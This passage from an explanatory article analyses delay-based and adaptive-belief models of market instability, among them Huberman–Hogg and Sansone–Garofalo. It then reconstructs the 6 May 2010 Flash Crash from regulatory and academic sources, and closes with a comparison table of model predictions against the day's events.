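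These comparisons overstate the effect of copying alone, because the herding version also adds random movements to the share of traders using each rule. Li's other simulations avoid this problem by varying v within the herding model, and prices and returns still become more volatile as v rises. But v speeds up every change of rule, including those that traders make because of profits. The model therefore does not separate herding in Bikhchandani and Sharma's sense from many traders reacting quickly to the same results.

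More intense switching, by contrast, lowers the volatility of returns in Li's model. As switching intensifies, the gap between price and value becomes less variable at first, then more variable. Longer windows raise volatility throughout the range Li tests, up to 20. The gaps are even larger in further simulations with windows long enough to restore stability in the noise-free model.

### Programs choosing between computers

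Computer scientists met the same problem in the late 1980s, in systems where many programs share a few machines. Suppose programs can run on either of two computers and are set to use the less busy one, but the load figures are ten seconds old. When one computer appears idle, programs move to it, and they keep moving for ten seconds after it has filled up. The figures then show that the other computer is free, so the programs move back.

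Huberman and Hogg described such systems in 1988 with an equation for programs that choose on imperfect and delayed information. In its simplest form, with f the share of programs on the first computer, it is

f′(t) = α·[ρ(f(t−τ)) − f(t)].

Each program reconsiders its choice at an average rate α, and ρ is the chance that it then prefers the first computer. *Learning in Multi-level Stochastic games with Delayed Information* (2013) reports that Kephart, Hogg and Huberman (1989) simulated the individual programs and found that they behaved as the equation predicts. The share of programs using each computer can settle, oscillate or become chaotic, depending on the delay and on how the computers' performance varies with load.

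Near the steady split, whether delay causes instability depends on how sharply programs react to crowding. Let s be the drop in ρ for each unit rise in f. If s is below 1, the split is stable whatever the delay. If s is 2, it becomes unstable once the delay exceeds about 1.2 times the average interval between a program's decisions. Uncertainty about the loads reduces s, because programs that sometimes misjudge which computer is better don't all move at once. In the logit formula, a low intensity of choice also reduces s.

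*Beliefs and Cooperation* reports a similar result for agents deciding whether to contribute to a common good. Among agents with what it calls opportunistic expectations, long delays and little uncertainty destabilise the group. Adding uncertainty or making the agents more diverse stabilises it regardless of the delay.

In the late-correction equation, varied delays make the market more stable. If every trader has the same delay, the strength of the correction times the delay must stay below 1.57 for the price to be stable. If the delays are instead spread evenly between zero and twice the average, the traders together respond to an average of past prices, as in the a = b row of the table, and the limit on strength times average delay rises to 2.47. Traders with short delays start correcting the price before those with long delays react, so the corrections no longer all come at the wrong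 time.

Variety can arise without a designer imposing it. Hogg and Huberman (1991), in *Controlling chaos in distributed systems*, describe a reward scheme that increases the number of programs using effective strategies and reduces the number using others. An almost uniform population becomes diverse, and the chaos disappears. *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics* gives an example in which strategies differ in how old their information is. At the start, 99% of the agents use the strategy with the shortest delay and the system is unstable, but it stabilises once agents can switch strategies.

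Rewarding success thus stabilises the computing system, whereas in Brock and Hommes's market, switching to successful rules can destabilise the price. The most likely reason is that crowding affects rewards differently in the two systems. A program that moves to a busy computer slows it down for everyone, so the system rewards programs that avoid the crowd, but a trader who joins a crowd of buyers raises the crowd's profits for a while.

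## What happens when delayed trend followers and contrarians trade together?

In 2007, Sansone and Garofalo published a model in *Physica A* in which fundamentalists, trend followers and contrarians all act on old prices, and traders switch between following trends and betting against them. Without any random shocks, the model generates chaotic prices whose daily changes resemble those of the S&P 500. Most of the chaos comes from an equation for the traders' attitude to risk, and the highest Lyapunov exponent occurs in a market with no trend followers, so the model doesn't strongly support the idea that delayed trend followers make markets chaotic.

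### Orders, risk and switching

A market maker moves the price in proportion to the net order:

r = μ·[n·U + (1 − n)·(q·T + (1 − q)·C)].

Here r is the price's rate of return and μ is the market maker's speed. U, T and C are the orders of fundamentalists, trend followers and contrarians. Fundamentalists make up a fixed share n of the traders. The others are technical traders, who look only at past prices, and a share q of them follow trends.

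Let x be the logarithm of the price divided by the fundamental value, so x is about 0.01 when the price is 1% too high. The value grows at a steady rate g. Each fundamentalist orders in proportion to the gap at some earlier time. Some react at once, some react to prices from the market's first day, and all delays in between are equally common. Together, their orders add up every gap since the market opened:

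U(t) = −a·∫₀ᵗ x(t−τ) dτ.

From one moment to the next, this sum changes only by the latest gap, so U′ = −a·x. Sansone and Garofalo then add a term for risk:

U′ = −a·x − s·U,  with  s′ = δ·(U² − V).

The variable s represents the fundamentalists' attitude to risk. They scale back their orders when s is positive and expand them when it is negative, whether they are buying or selling. Orders larger than √V raise s and smaller orders lower it, and δ sets how quickly s changes.

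Technical traders respond to past returns instead of past gaps, and each group has its own s:

T′ = b·r − s·T  and  C′ = −c·r − s·C.

Finally, technical traders move towards the rule that is earning more:

q′ = cot(πq) + z·P′·(T − C).

The product P′·(T − C) is the difference in profit between the two rules, and z is the switching speed. The cotangent term pulls q back towards one half, and this pull grows without limit as q approaches 0 or 1, so neither rule ever disappears.

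The article's equations cannot be run as printed. The text gives the share of fundamentalists as 60%, but the table lists the same results under 40%. The text also sets V at 54,000, which would make typical orders 54,000 times too large. In the printed equations, technical traders respond to the logarithm of the return, which is undefined when the price falls. In a longer working paper from 2005, Sansone and Garofalo use a share of 40%, a V of 1/54,000 and the plain return, as in the equations above. They report similar results, so the errors are probably misprints rather than faults in the simulations.

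### Chaos that comes and goes

In the main simulation, half of the technical traders follow trends, nobody switches strategy, and the price starts 10% above value. Sansone and Garofalo discarded the first 5,000 days and compared the next 4,035 with the S&P 500 from 1990 to 2005. The variance of daily returns is 0.000110 in the simulation and 0.000103 in the index. Kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme returns are, is 6.1 in the simulation and 6.7 in the index, compared with 3 for a bell curve. The simulation's Lyapunov exponent is 0.25 per day, so a tiny difference between two runs doubles about every 2.8 days.

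The results depend heavily on the share of fundamentalists.

| Fundamentalists | Variance of returns | Kurtosis | Lyapunov exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.00115 | 4.1 | 0.27 |
| 40% | 0.00011 | 6.1 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.00004 | 5.2 | 0.17 |
| 60% | 0.00035 | 1.6 | 0.11 |
| 70% | 0.00043 | 1.5 | 0.03 |
| 80% | 0.00024 | 1.8 | 0.04 |
| 90% | 0.00029 | 6.4 | 0.04 |
| 100% | 0.00038 | 22.1 | 0.54 |

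Without fundamentalists, technical traders drive the price permanently away from value. With 20% fundamentalists, the fundamentalists can still bring it back, but the swings keep growing. In the latter market, trend followers and contrarians sometimes synchronise, meaning that their orders offset each other. Fundamentalists then pull the price steadily back towards value until the synchronisation ends and the price becomes erratic again. At other times, trend followers and contrarians trade in the same direction because their orders still reflect old returns and their attitudes to risk have diverged.

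Sansone and Garofalo describe the motion as quasi-periodic when fundamentalists make up at least 60% of the market, but not all of it. Quasi-periodic motion has an exponent of zero, and the estimate of 0.11 is noticeably higher. Their estimates seem to be off by several hundredths, since another run they call periodic has an exponent of 0.07. Errors of that size can't explain the value of 0.25 in the main simulation.

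Even so, small changes can remove the chaos. In the working paper, Sansone and Garofalo also vary the market maker's speed, which is 60 in the main simulation. The exponents indicate chaos at speeds of 10 and 30, regular motion at 20, 40 and 50, and chaos from 60 to 100. A regular cycle also replaces the chaos if the fundamental value grows four times as fast.

Faster switching makes returns more volatile. As z rises from 5 to 80, the variance rises from 0.000104 to 0.000324, so a typical daily move grows from about 1.0% to 1.8%. Slow switching has almost no effect on the variance, which at z = 5 is slightly below its level without switching. Sansone and Garofalo explain that trend following usually earns more than contrarian trading here because the price rises in the long run, so faster switching creates more trend followers. Kurtosis changes less regularly, from 5.4 at z = 10 to 10.5 at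 z = 30 and 7.8 at z = 80.

A weakness of these runs is that the switching equation counts profits in dollars while the fundamental value grows about 3.5-fold over the recorded days, so the same percentage move causes much more switching at the end of a run than at the beginning. Sansone and Garofalo give no exponents for the runs with switching, so it is unclear whether switching makes the price more chaotic or only more volatile.

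### Why fundamentalists alone never settle

To isolate the effect of the delays, take a market of fundamentalists and drop the risk term. Then x′ = μ·U − g and U′ = −a·x. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

x″ = −μa·x.

This is the equation for a weight on a frictionless spring. The price swings around its fundamental value forever, and the swings stay the same size. With the published values, μ = 60 and a = 6.33, each full swing takes 2π/√(μa), or about a third of a day.

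The late correction in the previous section reached the limit of stability when it lagged by a quarter of a cycle. A sum of all past gaps between price and value always lags by exactly that much, because it peaks just as the price returns to value. This market is therefore on the border between stability and instability however weakly the traders react, unlike a market with a fixed delay.

The endless swings also depend on the questionable assumption that the number of active traders in effect grows every day, because the integral adds up orders from every delay without dividing by the length of the past. If a fixed number of traders spread their delays evenly over the past, the swings would slowly die out, halving each time the market's age increased sixteenfold.

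For technical traders, the delays cancel out. The sum of all returns since the market opened is the total price change so far, so without the risk term

T = b·log[P(t)/P(0)].

Trend followers as a group then respond to the latest price with no delay. Contrarians (c = 0.22) offset most of the trend followers' orders (b = 0.25), but the small remainder makes the swings grow, doubling about every 2.6 days with 40% fundamentalists. Trend followers therefore destabilise this market, but the swings grow at a constant rate, so they are not chaotic. They would die out if contrarians reacted slightly more strongly than trend followers.

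### A thermostat for traders

The risk term comes from physics, by way of an earlier model. Thurner, Dockner and Gaunersdorfer (2002), in *Asset Price Dynamics in a Model of Investors*, describe a market of fundamentalists who each use price data of a different frequency. Their equations have the same structure as the Nosé-Hoover thermostat, a method for keeping simulated particles at a chosen temperature. For one particle on a spring, with position y, velocity v and friction ζ, the thermostat equations are

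y′ = v,  v′ = −y − ζ·v,  ζ′ = k·(v² − 1).

The friction rises and slows the particle when it moves too fast, and turns negative and speeds it up when it moves too slowly. Szumiński and Llibre (2026) explain in *Trigonometric Nosé-Hoover oscillator* that the number k sets how quickly the friction responds. If y is the gap between price and value, v the orders and ζ the attitude to risk, these are Sansone and Garofalo's equations for a market of fundamentalists with a constant value.

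Such a system can be chaotic without any trend followers. For k = 1, *Ergodicity of a Singly-Thermostated Harmonic Oscillator* (Hoover, Sprott and Hoover, 2015) reports a largest Lyapunov exponent of 0.0139 from some starting points and zero from others. *Deterministic Time-Reversible Thermostats* (2015) reports that only about 6% of the possible motion is chaotic.

The risk term also prevents the market from becoming calm. If orders stay small, s keeps falling until it is negative, and the orders then grow by themselves. Sansone and Garofalo show that a steady state exists only if the parameters satisfy an exact equation, so there is practically no stable state for delays to disrupt.

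The economic case for the term is weak. Sansone and Garofalo argue that traders become more cautious as their open positions grow. But U is a flow of orders, and a trader who buys a little every day can build up a large position without s rising. It's also unclear why a trader with a negative s should buy more because she is already buying.

The market with only fundamentalists has an exponent of 0.54, more than twice that of the main simulation. Sansone and Garofalo attribute this to delayed overreaction, which makes the swings larger. But without the risk term, the same overreaction gives an exponent of zero, because the market then behaves like a frictionless spring, and two such springs never separate exponentially. An exponent of 0.54 is also not especially high for a market that swings so quickly. A small difference grows by about 19% per swing, compared with 9% in the example of Hoover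 and colleagues.

The starting point may also matter, since it determines whether a Nosé-Hoover oscillator is regular or chaotic. This market starts with orders about 140 times √V. In the working paper's version, the largest daily gain after day 4,000 is still 11%, close to the initial gap of 10%, so the starting conditions may still be affecting the market.

### Chaos without delays

Other models produce chaos from trend following and contrarian trading without a delay or a risk term. *Dynamical Models of Stock Prices Based on Technical Trading Rules Part II* (Wang, 2014) considers traders who compare the latest price with its five-day average. They follow the trend when the price is within about 2.7% of the average and trade against the trend when the price is further away.

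The outcome depends on the strength of the traders' orders, which Wang calls a₁. When a₁ is 0.049, a 1% price jump starts a trend that fades, and the price settles at a new level. At 0.26, the traders push the price so far that they turn contrarian and bring it back, then start following the trend again. The price is chaotic. At 0.39, it jumps between far above and far below its average. In two ranges of a₁ between these values, the price falls towards zero or rises to very high values.

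Steady prices in this model are stable when traders are weak, although Wang states that they are always unstable. Near a steady price, the next return is 10a₁ times a weighted sum of the last four returns, with weights of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The weights add up to 2, so a small return dies out if a₁ is below 0.05. This agrees with Wang's simulations, where the price still converges when a₁ is 0.0498. However, the final price is very sensitive to a₁. After a jump from a price of 10, it settles at about 41 when a₁ is 0.0497 and about 72 when a₁ is 0.0498.

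In *Imitation and contrarian behavior*, Corcos, Eckmann and colleagues model a market in which chaos arises solely from how traders change their opinions. Each trader is either optimistic or pessimistic about the price, and asks a sample of others for their view. She changes her mind if enough of them disagree with her, or if too many agree, because she then expects the trend to end. For many combinations of these thresholds, the share of optimists moves chaotically, even with infinitely many traders, when the model has no randomness. Imitation creates bubbles that grow faster than exponentially, and contrarian behaviour ends them. Because these traders copy each other, this is closer to herding than to correlated response.

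In both models, traders change sides when a price move or a majority becomes too large. If each trader keeps to the same rule, the results can be much simpler. Yu and Rocha (2026) simulate 1,000 traders in *Network versus market information in coupled opinion-return dynamics*. Of these, 10% trade at random, and each of the others always follows or always opposes a signal.

When the signal is the market's last return, the price keeps moving in the same direction if contrarians make up less than 45% of traders. Above 45%, it changes direction every period, apart from the effect of the random traders. With 80% contrarians, the reversals are large and the market is volatile because the contrarians all respond to the same return at once. If each contrarian instead responds mainly to the opinions of a few contacts, some buy while others sell, and the price moves much less.

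### What a match with the S&P 500 can prove

Sansone and Garofalo chose their parameters to make the simulated returns resemble the index, so the resemblance is not a successful prediction. The average return matches because they set g to the index's growth rate. They could adjust more than ten other numbers to fit the variance, kurtosis and skewness.

Other properties fit less well. Daily returns on the index are almost uncorrelated, while the model's returns are significantly correlated over short periods. Large moves tend to follow large moves in both, but this volatility clustering fades much faster in the model. Sansone and Garofalo get closer to the long-run behaviour of the index by letting a higher price raise the fundamental value. But their equation for this, as printed, would make the value grow by more than 50% a day, so it too probably contains a misprint.

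Some of the model's daily statistics may also reflect how rarely the price was recorded. Without the risk term, the price swings around value two or three times a day, but it was recorded only once a day. For 70% fundamentalists, the kurtosis is 1.5, the same as for a smooth sine wave sampled at intervals unrelated to its period. In the earlier model by Thurner and colleagues, the correlation between one day's return and the next is close to −0.5, according to Sansone and Garofalo's working paper. That correlation is expected if each day's gap between price and value is unrelated to the previous day's, because a price that happens to be too high today produces a rise today and, on average, a fall tomorrow.

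Several other mechanisms produce similar statistics. Thurner's *A Dynamical Thermostat Approach To Financial Asset Price Dynamics* uses only three equations, which describe the price, traders who exploit mispricing, and those traders' aversion to risk. The model has no technical traders, yet it produces frequent extreme returns and volatility clustering. Its tail exponent, which is lower when extreme returns are more common, ranges from 1.4 to 3.3 depending on how quickly traders respond and how strongly they move the price. In real markets the exponent is about 3.

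*A noise trader model as a generator of apparent financial power laws* (Alfarano and Lux, 2007) reproduces these patterns with a very simple market. *Leverage causes fat tails and clustered volatility* (Thurner, Farmer and Geanakoplos, 2012) attributes them to leverage, meaning trading with borrowed money. *A Stochastic Chartist–Fundamentalist Model with Time Delays* (Dibeh and Harmanani, 2012) combines delays with random shocks and also produces market-like prices when the delays are long. Delay is therefore one of several possible explanations for these patterns, and a delay model's good fit to the data gives little reason to prefer it.

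### Looking for chaos in real prices

A more direct test is to estimate a Lyapunov exponent from market prices. One common method searches a price history for similar stretches and measures how quickly they diverge afterwards. But similar stretches of a random series also diverge, because different shocks follow each one. *"Chaos" in energy and commodity markets* (2016) cites two papers by Tanaka, Aihara and Taki on positive exponents from random data.

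Studies of individual markets have reached different conclusions about whether prices are chaotic. In 1999, Serletis and Gogas concluded that the North American markets for natural gas liquids were chaotic. *"Butterfly Effect" vs Chaos in Energy Futures Markets* (2016) reports a positive exponent for natural gas, based on 6,042 prices between 1990 and 2014, but the estimate's reliability was only about 49%, too low to count as strong evidence of chaos. *Evidence of chaos and nonlinear dynamics in the Peruvian financial market* (2015) found a nonlinear relationship between past and present share prices of the mining company Minsur, but its tests could not establish chaos.

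Corcos and colleagues attribute the unclear evidence from share prices to noise and short price records, which also make chaos hard to rule out. Sansone and Garofalo avoided both problems by calculating the exponent from their own equations, which included no outside events and could be run for as many days as they wanted.

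## What happened on 6 May 2010?

The Flash Crash is unusually well documented because US regulators had a record of every trade and the accounts behind it in the futures market where the fall began. The staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published a joint report on 30 September 2010. The report's summary, printed in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), traces the crash to a very large automated sale in a market already short of buyers. Researchers have since disputed parts of this account, including the role of high-frequency traders.

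### A nervous day and a large order

The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. Each contract is worth $50 times the index, which came to about $55,000 that afternoon, and its price moves in ticks of a quarter of an index point. Investors use it to bet on the whole US share market or to protect themselves against a fall. SPY, an exchange-traded fund, tracks the same index. Arbitrageurs normally keep the two prices in line by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other.

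Share prices fell for much of the day on news about European government debt. By 2:30 p.m. New York time, the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5%. Offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion, so a large sale would push the price down further than it would have that morning.

At 2:32, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already owned. The regulators did not name the company, but press reports identified it as Waddell & Reed. For a sale at least as large within the previous year, the company had sold partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. This time it used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and the sale took about 20 minutes.

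Under this rule, if traders exchanged 20,000 contracts in one minute, the program would try to sell 1,800 in the next. If they exchanged 80,000, it would try to sell 7,200. But volume can also rise because traders are passing the same contracts back and forth, and the program would then sell faster even though nobody wanted to hold more.

### Four and a half minutes

High-frequency traders were among the first buyers and built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them, while the fund and others were also selling. The E-mini fell by about 3% in those four minutes. Arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold SPY or individual shares, which carried the fall into the share market.

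High-frequency traders then began buying contracts and quickly reselling them to each other, which the regulators compared to passing a hot potato. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all contracts traded, but together bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price dropped another 1.7% in those seconds, to 1,056. Offers to buy had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

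At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The safeguard is meant to interrupt chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. One such sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* (2017) that the exchange allowed these orders to move the E-mini by no more than six index points, or about 0.6%. During the pause, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. The market then reopened with an auction like the one that starts each trading day.

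Prices steadied when trading resumed, and soon began to rise. Over the next 23 minutes the E-mini gained 6.4%, according to a 2014 draft by Kirilenko and colleagues. The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and was still running, so more than half of its sale took place during the recovery. The price therefore did not simply follow the program's selling. The timing suggests that the pause helped by giving buyers a chance to return, but a single episode can't show how far the price would have fallen without it.

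### Shares for a cent

Many individual shares kept falling while the E-mini recovered. Market makers had set their programs to stop after extreme price moves, and staff then had to decide whether to restart them. The market makers told the regulators they had suspected errors in the price data, or feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some offered worse prices, some traded in smaller amounts, and many withdrew. Firms that usually fill small investors' orders themselves sent most of those orders to the exchanges instead, where few buyers were left.

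CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, lists when some well-known shares reached their lows. Procter & Gamble fell to $39.37 at 2:47:15, and the consulting firm Accenture fell to one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the E-mini resumed trading. The New York Stock Exchange had already slowed trading in both shares. CME suggests that sell orders then moved to other exchanges with fewer buyers. This can't explain the low in the manufacturer 3M, which by CME's times came almost five minutes before the New York exchange slowed trading in that share.

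The one-cent prices came from "stub quotes". Market makers had to offer both to buy and to sell, but those who didn't want to trade could quote absurd prices, such as a cent to buy or $100,000 to sell. When all the serious offers had gone, market orders traded at these prices. Exchange-traded funds, which include SPY, were affected most. About 160 of them briefly lost almost all their value, according to InvestmentNews' *Biggest loser in May 6 plunge?*.

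But such prices were rare. Investors traded about 2 billion shares between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 98% of them within 10% of their 2:40 price. Most shares were back near their earlier prices by about 3:00. The Dow, which had been down by nearly 1,000 points, closed 348 points lower.

After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, used their rules on "clearly erroneous" trades to cancel trades at prices 60% or more away from the 2:40 price, as the SEC recounts in the Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc* (2010). They cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments*. If a share had stood at $100 at 2:40, they cancelled a sale at $40 but let one at $41 stand.

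The possibility that exchanges would cancel trades may have discouraged buyers. A firm that buys a cheap share and sells a related one to limit its risk loses that protection if an exchange cancels only one of the trades. Late or unreliable data added to the uncertainty, although the regulators did not consider data delays the main cause of the crash.

### Who bought and who sold

Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun studied the E-mini's audit trail for 3–6 May. The trail records each trade's buyer and seller accounts, price, quantity and time to the nearest second. It also shows which side traded aggressively, meaning it accepted a price already on offer. The data exclude orders that never led to a trade, so the researchers could not see offers that traders withdrew.

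"The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market" groups accounts by how they traded, because E-mini traders have no official categories. It first identifies accounts that traded often but held small positions. On average over 3–5 May, such an account had to end the day with a net position of at most 5% of its trading volume, and its position during the day could typically differ from that closing position by at most 0.5% of its volume. The 16 most active accounts that passed were labelled "High Frequency Traders", and the others that passed were labelled "Market Makers". These labels stayed fixed on 6 May, so an account could not drop out of its group by behaving differently in the crash.

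The researchers call accounts that end the day with a large net purchase or sale "fundamental" buyers and sellers. The name is misleading here, because such traders need not be fundamentalists. The mutual fund, for example, was a "fundamental" seller, yet its program sold without regard to price. The table lists these accounts as net buyers and net sellers.

| Group | Definition | Accounts on 6 May | Share of volume, 3–5 May | Share of volume, 6 May |
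|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | Low holdings, most active | 16 | 34.2% | 28.6% |
| Market makers | Low holdings, less active | 179 | 10.5% | 9.0% |
| Net buyers | Net purchase of at least 15% of own volume | 1,263 | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| Net sellers | Net sale of at least 15% of own volume | 1,276 | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| Opportunistic traders | All others trading 10 or more contracts | 5,808 | 30.8% | 40.1% |
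| Small traders | Fewer than 10 contracts | 6,880 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Between 2:32 and the pause, the net sellers sold about 83,600 more contracts than they bought, and the net buyers bought about 49,700 more than they sold, leaving a gap of about 34,000 contracts. High-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and market makers never held more than 1,500, so together they could absorb only a small part of the gap. Opportunistic traders took most of the rest, buying about 31,400 more than they sold. Many were probably arbitrageurs selling shares at the same time.

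The fund sold about 35,000 contracts, roughly as many as the gap. If it had stayed out and everyone else had traded as they did, the net buyers could have bought nearly everything the other net sellers sold. But those other sellers together sold more than the fund, about 49,000 contracts, and some may have sold because the price was falling. Net selling was even larger during the recovery, at about 110,000 contracts, but by then the net buyers were buying just as many.

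### How high-frequency traders moved with the price

Kirilenko and colleagues compared the change in each group's holdings every second with the price changes in that second and the previous 20. On 3–5 May, when the price rose by one tick, high-frequency traders bought about 32 more contracts in the same second than they would have at an unchanged price. They bought another 17 in the next second and eight in the one after that. These firms therefore behaved like trend followers over a few seconds, but about ten seconds after the rise they started to sell. Market makers instead sold about 14 contracts in the second when the price rose.

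These are averages, and price changes explain only about 2% of the variation in high-frequency traders' purchases and sales from one second to the next. These firms also did more than follow past price moves. In the second after they bought, the price rose by an average of 17% of a tick, and most of that rise remained 20 seconds later.

The 2014 draft describes a strategy that would produce this pattern. Suppose other traders are selling, and buyers at 1,000.00 want only 100 more contracts. A fast firm sells them all 100 and immediately offers to buy at 999.75, the next price down. If the selling continues, the firm buys its contracts back at that price and makes $1,250. Slower traders lose because the firm sells to them just before the price drops.

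The trading records fit this description. On 3–5 May, high-frequency traders made 34% of all aggressive sales. Their share of these sales was 55% in the last 100 contracts before the price fell, but only 15% in the first 100 afterwards.

The researchers then tested whether these habits changed during the crash. While the price was falling on 6 May, high-frequency traders sold about 33 contracts in the same second for each tick of the fall, compared with 31 at other times. Neither this figure nor their overall trading pattern differed significantly from normal. Market makers, however, almost stopped cushioning small falls. They usually bought about 15 contracts in the second when the price fell by a tick, but during the crash they bought only about one, and sold about 11 a second later.

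The finding that high-frequency trading did not change during the fall is less certain than it sounds. The fall lasted less than 14 minutes, a short period for such an estimate. For trades in the same second, the data are compatible with a change of anywhere from about 13 fewer contracts per tick to 15 more. The result also covers only 16 accounts and leaves out some very fast arbitrageurs, who were classed as opportunistic traders. The pattern did change during the recovery, when high-frequency traders began to sell as the price rose.

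### From "exacerbated" to "did not change"

The first version of the study by Kirilenko and colleagues is dated 1 October 2010, a day after the joint report, which had drawn on the study's preliminary results. In the 2011 draft, the researchers concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had "exacerbated" it. They kept that word in the May 2014 draft, arguing that these firms made the fall worse by taking the last offers to buy and by selling off their holdings when few buyers remained. They also recommended that exchanges make more use of short trading pauses.

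The main finding of the 2017 article is that high-frequency traders' trading pattern "did not change when prices fell". The article no longer includes the word "exacerbated" or the recommendation, but it still reports that these firms sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively shortly before the pause, while the price fell significantly further.

The draft and the article differ mostly in interpretation, and many of their numbers are identical. In both, high-frequency traders' share of aggressive sales just before a price fall drops from 55% on 3–5 May to 39% on 6 May. The researchers present this in the draft as part of "significant changes" in how these firms traded, but in the article they call the firms' behaviour in the two periods "qualitatively similar". The drop does not support the idea that high-frequency traders became more aggressive than usual, since opportunistic traders made up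 most of the difference.

Both conclusions can be true. A firm may follow the same rule every day and still do more damage when there are few buyers. The 2,000 contracts were worth about $110 million, a small fraction of the nearly $6 billion of buy offers in the morning but almost twice the amount left at 2:45. The article doesn't establish whether the price would have fallen less without these firms. According to the article, its baseline comparison of holdings and prices supports no causal conclusions, because each affects the other.

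The 2014 draft acknowledges that other researchers probably cannot check the results because the account records are confidential. According to the draft, the CFTC also closed academic access to the relevant data after the first results came out. The team therefore could not estimate how much high-frequency trading costs market makers, a central step in the draft's argument that such trading makes markets more fragile.

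### Was the fund's sale a "red herring"?

The fund's 75,000 contracts were only about 1.5% of the E-minis traded that day. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reported that about 250 firms traded the contract between 2:00 and 3:00. Regulators singled out the fund because it placed only sell orders from 2:32 to 2:51. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that Eric Hunsader, head of the market data company Nanex, called the fund's program a red herring.

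Nanex argued that the fund's program never sold aggressively but posted offers and waited for buyers, which puts less pressure on the price than selling to whoever is already bidding. But Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen studied the fund's trades and found that half of its sell orders were market orders, as Kirilenko and colleagues note. The fund's share of daily volume is also a poor measure of the sale's importance, since much of that volume came from traders who soon reversed their positions. The fund's sales were large compared with the gap of 34,000 contracts between net sellers and net buyers.

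Menkveld and Yueshen offer an additional explanation, that the link between the E-mini and SPY may have broken down. Arbitrageurs normally let a seller of futures reach buyers in the share market. If they stop trading, the seller has to find buyers among futures traders alone, and the price has to fall further to attract them.

The evidence for a complete break is mixed. Arbitrage firms told the regulators that they were buying E-minis and selling SPY or shares during the steepest part of the fall. SPY fell by more than 6% in those four and a half minutes, and the E-mini by more than 5%, so the selling reached the share market. The large net purchases by opportunistic traders also suggest that there was no complete break. A brief failure in the last seconds before the pause is still possible, because those purchases are totals for the whole fall.

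### Did one-sided trading give a warning?

David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara argued in 2011 that trading had become dangerously one-sided hours before the crash, citing abnormally high values of their measure, VPIN. To calculate it, they divide trading into blocks of equal volume, take the difference between purchases and sales in each block as a share of the total, and average the results over recent blocks. A block with 70% purchases and 30% sales counts as 0.4. A high average is meant to warn market makers that they may be trading with better-informed traders, which gives them a reason to withdraw.

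Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko disputed this in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014). They found that the measure peaked after the crash and was a poor predictor of short-term volatility. Its limited predictive power came mainly from a mechanical link with trading volume. Part of the problem is how the measure identifies whether the buyer or the seller started each trade. Easley and colleagues estimated this from price changes over short intervals, so a volatile price can make trading look one-sided.

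Critics of VPIN make a strong case against it as an early warning, but their case does not cast doubt on the imbalance during the crash, because the audit trail shows that directly.

### Navinder Sarao's deceptive orders

In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao at the request of the United States. Sarao traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London, and US authorities accused him of "spoofing", or placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before they trade. Other traders may take a large offer to sell as a sign that the price is about to fall and lower their own prices, which lets the spoofer buy from them cheaply.

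According to the US complaint, Sarao used a program on 6 May that placed several large sell orders a little above the current price and moved them as the price changed, so they were unlikely to trade. For about two hours, these orders were worth roughly $170–200 million and made up 20–29% of all offers to sell in the E-mini's order book. The CFTC argued that they contributed to an imbalance in the order book, one of the conditions that led to the crash. The 2010 joint report had traced the crash to other causes.

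Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. In January 2020, a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home confinement and the four months he had already spent in a British prison. The conviction establishes that he deceived other traders over several years, but the court did not have to decide whether he caused the Flash Crash. The US law that specifically bans spoofing took effect in 2011, after the crash.

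The authorities say Navinder Sarao switched off his trading program at about 2:40, just before the steepest fall, which counts against the claim that he played a major part. His orders could still have contributed by discouraging buyers earlier in the afternoon. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin examined this possibility in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2017) and concluded that his orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash. They found the data consistent with the regulators' original explanation, which was that a large sale had been executed disruptively in poor market conditions.

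## Was the Flash Crash the instability that the models describe?

The Flash Crash was mostly not the instability that the models describe. In the adaptive belief and delay models, prices swing without an outside shock because traders respond to past prices and profits. On 6 May 2010 the shock came from a fund that wanted to sell $4.1 billion of futures regardless of price. Feedback then probably deepened the fall, but it worked mainly through trading volume and the supply of buyers, which most of the models leave out.

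### Six predictions

| Question | In the models | On 6 May 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the fall start inside the market? | Yes, swings need no news or outside order | Only partly: bad news and one fund's sale came first |
| Were the main sellers following a trend? | Yes, they sell because the price has fallen | The fund was not, high-frequency traders were over a few seconds, and the motives of most others are unknown |
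| Did delay matter? | Yes, late reactions can make the price overshoot | Probably, because buyers came late, but there is no sign of trend followers using old prices |
| Did traders switch rules? | Yes, towards rules that recently made money | No sign of it, though many market makers stopped trading |
| Did prices cycle? | Yes, past a threshold | No, there was one fall and one recovery |
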